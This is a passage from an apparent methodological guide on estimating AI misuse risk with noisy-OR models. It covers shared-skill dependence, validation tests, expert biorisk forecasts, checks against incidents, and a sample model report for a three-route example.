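| Block one route | 36.0% | 27.0% |
| Block two routes | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Halve the share of attempts that involve the skill | 33.0% | 22.8% |
| Remove the skill entirely | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Blocking one route cuts the true risk by 14%, compared with the 26% estimated under independence. The reduction is smaller because an actor who has the skill and loses route A will usually succeed on B or C, and an actor without the skill had little chance on A anyway. Removing the shared skill cuts the true risk by 54%, from 31.25% to 14.3%, more than blocking any two routes would.

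The independence assumption makes blocking a route look three times as valuable as it is, and removing the skill twice as valuable. Errors this large can change a spending decision. Suppose actors make 100 attempts a year, each success causes $1 million of damage, and blocking route A would cost $8 million a year. Under independence, the block would prevent about 13 successes a year, saving $13 million, so it would be worth funding. With the shared skill, it would prevent only about four, saving $4 million, which is less than it costs.

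To estimate the benefit of removing a shared cause, the evaluator needs to know how that cause works. The common-cause term that matched the shared-skill example gave a similar total risk, 33.4%. But if the developer could prevent the shared event in that model, each route would still work 8.75% of the time, and the combined probability would be 24.0%, a reduction of 28%. This is about half the reduction that the skill node gives. Both models fit the same results for single routes and pairs, so the evaluator cannot tell from those results alone which reduction is right. A copula is even less useful for this estimate because it does not identify anything that a developer could remove.

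If the AI system supplies the shared skill, the developer might be able to train the system not to provide that kind of help. If actors bring the skill themselves, changing the system will not remove it, although the developer could restrict who has access. Testers could investigate the skill's source by disabling the relevant kind of help and measuring every route again. If all three success rates fell toward 5%, that would support the skill-node estimate.

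Dependence also changes how much a new capability matters. A fourth 20% route adds 10.2 percentage points to the combined probability if the routes are independent, but only 3.6 points if it relies on the same skill, with the same success rates. Improving the skill itself can matter far more. If a new version of the system doubled the share of attempts that involve the skill from 20% to 40%, the combined probability with the original three routes would rise by 17 points, to 48.2%.

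The correction also changes the release decision for a developer with a 40% limit, because it lowers the estimate from 48.8% to 31.25%. An evaluator should have evidence for the shared skill before relying on the lower figure, since a mistaken correction could lead the developer to release a system whose risk is over the limit. If the evidence is weak, the evaluator can use the noisy-OR result for the release decision and still use the skill node to compare safeguards.

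## Checking and reporting the estimate

Waiting to see whether the harm occurs is a poor test of a misuse estimate. Suppose one model puts the annual probability of a rare harm at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without the harm is 97% under the first model and 86% under the second, so that outcome would be unsurprising under either. The evaluator therefore has to check the parts of the model and how it combines them.

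*A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013) describes seven kinds of test for models that rest on expert opinion. The framework comes from psychometrics, which measures things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence. Jackson and colleagues, at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, adapt five of the seven to AI cyber risk. None of the tests can prove a model right. Pitchforth and Mengersen explain that a modeler often can't say whether a model has passed a particular test, and has to weigh the evidence from all of them.

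### Checking the arithmetic at the extremes

One quick test is to enter extreme values for which the right answer is obvious. Pitchforth and Mengersen's example comes from a model of airport queues: if no passengers arrive, the model should be certain that the airport processes none. A noisy-OR has several such cases:

- If every route has a probability of zero, the result should equal the leak.
- If any route is certain to work, the result should be 100%.
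- If there is no leak and only route A can work, the result should equal route A's probability.
- If the model has a node for a shared skill, giving the skill to every actor or to none should produce the separate results for those two groups, which were 99.2% and 14.3% in the earlier example.

These checks catch mistakes in a spreadsheet or a program, but they can't detect a wrong choice of gate. For example, a model that treats three necessary steps as alternatives still passes the first three checks.

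### Testing the list of routes and the gate

Content validity is the extent to which a model covers its subject. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a cyber model that falls short because it leaves out social engineering. Pitchforth and Mengersen ask whether the model contains "all and only" the relevant factors, which for a noisy-OR means including every route exactly once.

To look for missing routes, the evaluator can ask two experts who have not seen the list to each write their own. Suppose each expert names six routes and four appear on both lists, for a total of eight different routes. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from two samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 6 × 6 / 4, or nine routes, so one is probably still missing. But the method assumes that the two lists are independent. Experts with the same training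 tend to think of the same routes, which increases the overlap and makes the combined list look more complete than it is.

Face validity means that the model looks right to experts. Pitchforth and Mengersen call this the weakest kind of validity. Modelers often ask the experts who helped build the model, and people rarely disagree with their own judgments. It is better to reserve some experts for checking and ask them about the structure and the probabilities separately.

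Pitchforth and Mengersen also describe a harder test, in which experts try to pick the real model out of several plausible versions. For a noisy-OR, the evaluator could make three drawings of the same three capabilities, one with an OR gate, one with a CHOICE gate and one with an AND gate, hide the totals, and ask which drawing best describes what the actor would do. If the new experts often pick a different gate from the model's, the evaluator should settle the disagreement before refining the probabilities.

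### Comparing the formula with trials and incidents

Another test is to compare the model's estimate with other measures of the same risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. For a noisy-OR, the most useful comparison is a trial in which participants use the whole system on a safe version of the task. This trial tests the rule for combining the routes, though it can't show how likely real harm is.

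Suppose each of three routes works 20% of the time when people try it separately, and nobody succeeds without the system. If the routes are independent, about 49 of 100 participants with access to all three should succeed. If the routes depend on a shared skill, as in the earlier example, about 31 should. A trial of 100 people would usually distinguish these cases. A trial of 20 might not, because six or fewer would succeed about 7% of the time even if the routes were independent.

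A model can also be tested against past incidents. Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether it would have predicted two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month. In the other, a state-sponsored group ran an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A model whose routes all involved a person following an AI system's advice would not have predicted the second case. The evaluator should use a version of the model from before the incidents, because the right route is easy to add afterward.

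Incidents can also show that the list of routes is incomplete. In the three-route example with a 5% leak, only about 5% of successes happen without any of the listed routes. If three of ten known incidents used none of them, the list is probably missing something, because this would happen only about 1% of the time if the model were correct. However, public incidents are not a random sample. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may exaggerate some threats to increase demand. Incident records usually leave out failed attempts.

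### Forecasting the total directly

An evaluator can also ask experts to estimate the total risk directly instead of modeling it. The largest such study on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do by early 2026.

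The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, puts the median expert's baseline risk at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, and some other capabilities led to similar increases. The generalists' forecasts were similar. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

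Combining these forecasts with a noisy-OR would be a mistake. If three capabilities each raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, removing the baseline from each and applying the formula gives 3.9% for all three. But an expert who imagines AI matching top virologists probably also imagines it having many related abilities, so each 1.5% may already include much of the risk from the other two.

Direct forecasts also depend on judgments that can be wrong. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

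A later survey found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 153-participant laboratory trial described earlier. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The 30 superforecasters, who had strong track records, came closest, with a median of 16% for the AI group. The 17 virologists were furthest away, at 40%.

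After Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, 65 answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%; 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The forecasters also said their median estimate would be higher, at 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it.

Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. They also disagreed widely. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%. An evaluator can compare a noisy-OR estimate with forecasts like these, but should not assume the forecasts are right when the two differ.

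The comparison must also account for the number of attempts, since these forecasts are annual and cover all actors. Suppose forecasters put the annual risk of some harm at 1.5%, and a noisy-OR gives a 48.8% chance of success per attempt. These figures are consistent if there is about one attempt every 33 years. If the evaluator expects an attempt every year, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

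### Should experts estimate the parts or the total?

Risk modelers disagree about which method to trust more. Those who prefer to break the question down argue that narrow questions are easier to answer well. Two experts who estimate one actor's chance of completing route A are likely to have the same scenario in mind, so a difference in their answers reflects disagreement about the probability. If they estimate only the total, they may be imagining different scenarios without realizing it. Separate estimates also show where the risk comes from. A developer can't tell from a total of 49% how much blocking route A would help.

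Those who prefer to ask experts for the total argue that the choice of structure matters more than the accuracy of the parts. Attackers may put in more effort when attacks become profitable, defenders may respond to losses, and someone may invent an attack that is not on the list. An expert who estimates the total can account for all of this and anything else they know about the AI system, whereas a fixed model includes only what its designer thought of. If experts agree on every part but would disagree about the total, using one structure for all of them hides that disagreement.

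Experts who are asked directly for the total still need a structure for combining the considerations, but they apply it mentally, where nobody else can check the reasoning. Averaging many experts' estimates may have an advantage, since the average covers a wider range of assumptions than any single model does. It is still an open question which method estimates AI misuse more accurately.

Research on other kinds of forecast gives only partial guidance. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, cite earlier work showing that breaking a question down improves accuracy in some situations. In their experiment, 96 people forecast decisions such as whether Theresa May, then the UK's prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability, then estimated how likely success would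 have to be for the decision-maker to act and how likely it actually was. A participant who put the actual chance above the required one should also think that the decision-maker will probably act.

About 30% of the direct forecasts contradicted the participant's own estimates of the parts, and nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. Letting them revise their forecasts brought only a small improvement. An expert's total therefore often differs from the total implied by the parts, and the expert may not correct the difference without help. The difference also doesn't show which total is wrong.

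Righetti used both methods in his study of bioterrorism. After his 11 reviewers supplied their own values, they saw the total these implied and gave a final estimate, which could differ from it. Several changed the total, but Righetti found the model a good approximation overall. However, the reviewers had already read his reasoning and seen the calculated total, and either could have influenced their final answers, which weakens this support for the model.

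His model also shows how changing one part at a time can hide a risk. If AI alone raised the share of science graduates able to do the laboratory work to 10%, with nothing else changed, expected deaths would still be below 10,000 a year. If instead the only change were that one graduate in a million attempted an attack each year, expected deaths would be below 33,000. With both changes, they would be more than 100,000.

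An evaluator can get some of the benefits of both methods by asking the experts for the total before showing them any model, and then asking about the parts. If the parts combine to 49% but the experts' direct estimate is 20%, the evaluator can ask them to explain the difference. They may think the actor has time for only one route, in which case the model needs a CHOICE gate. If they can't give a reason, the evaluator should report both figures.

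### Symptoms of common failures

Several mistakes produce recognizable patterns in the results. The examples in the table use 20% routes and no leak unless they say otherwise.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The total climbs as the evaluator subdivides the list | Each part has kept the probability of the whole route | Splitting route A into two 20% variants raises the total from 48.8% to 59.0%, while two 10.6% variants leave it unchanged |
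| The total barely moves when the evaluator removes a route that should matter | The list is too long or repetitive, or the leak is too large | Removing one of ten routes lowers the total by 2.7 points, compared with 12.8 points for one of three |
| People with two capabilities succeed more often than the formula predicts | Synergy, or steps that the model treats as alternatives | 50% succeed instead of 36% |
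| People with two capabilities succeed less often than the formula predicts | A shared skill, or too little time to try both routes | 27% succeed instead of 36% |
| The total is below the known baseline | The leak is missing or too low | Three 1% routes give a total of 3%, but 5% of attempts succeed without AI |
| Experts accept every input but reject the total | The wrong gate, or something missing from the model | Experts expect 20%, which fits a CHOICE gate |

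Some of these patterns can also appear in a correct estimate. For example, removing a weak route should barely change the total. An estimate with none of these patterns may still be wrong, because two mistakes can cancel each other. If the evaluator lists route A twice and omits route C, the formula still gives 48.8%.

### A model report for the three-route example

A reader can look for these problems only if the evaluator publishes the assumptions behind the estimate. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed developers' reports on dangerous capabilities and found that companies usually did not explain why their results indicated safety. For instance, OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts in three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its high-risk threshold but had not crossed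 it, and did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what results would change it.

A report on a noisy-OR estimate can supply this information in about a page. Here is an example for routes A, B and C, with invented evidence:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely is one specified actor, with full use of the system, to cause the harm in one attempt of up to three months? |
| Gate | OR, because the actor has enough time and money to try all three routes |
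| Route A: 20% | In a trial on a safe version of the task, 24 of 100 people succeeded using the system only for this route. Removing the 5% baseline gives 0.19 / 0.95, or 20% |
| Route B: 20% | Mean estimate from six experts, who assumed that the actor would fail without the system |
| Route C: 20% | Mean estimate from the same experts, based on a benchmark that resembles the route only loosely. Their plausible range is 5% to 45% |
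| Leak: 5% | Five of 100 people succeeded in a control group that could use any method except the system |
| Dependence | The estimate assumes that the routes and the leak are independent, but nobody has tested this |
| Result | 51.4%, an uplift of 46.4 percentage points over the baseline |

The report should also show which inputs affect the total most. Route C's range of 5% to 45% would put the total between 42% and 67%. Chance variation in route A's trial has a smaller effect. The 95% confidence interval for the trial's success rate is about 17% to 33%, which puts the total between 47% and 57%. Route C is therefore the best candidate for a new test.

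A second table shows how the result would change under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Total | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes, as reported | 51.4% | 46.4 points |
| The shared skill from the earlier example | 34.7% | 29.7 points |
| The actor can try only one route | 24.0% | 19.0 points |
| A and B together succeed 50% of the time, before adding the leak | 62.0% | 57.0 points |
| Any possible dependence between the routes and the leak | 20–65% | 15–60 points |

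Finally, the evaluator should state in advance what evidence would change the estimate:

- **A trial of the whole system with 100 people.** About 51 successes would support the reported figure. About 35 would suggest a shared skill, and about 62 would suggest synergy.
- **Better information about the actor.** Evidence that the actor could afford only one route would reduce the estimate to 24%.
- **A closer test of route C.** Each one-point change in this route's probability would move the total by about 0.6 points.
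- **An incident that used none of the listed routes.** The evaluator would have to add a route or raise the leak.
- **A new version of the system, or better tools for using it.** Testers would need to measure all three routes again.

Jackson and colleagues stress that such models need regular reviews of their structure as well as their numbers, so the report should give a date for the next review.

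The trial of the whole system is the most urgent item for a developer with a 40% limit on the total. The reported estimate is over the limit and the shared-skill estimate is under it, so the decision depends on which is right.
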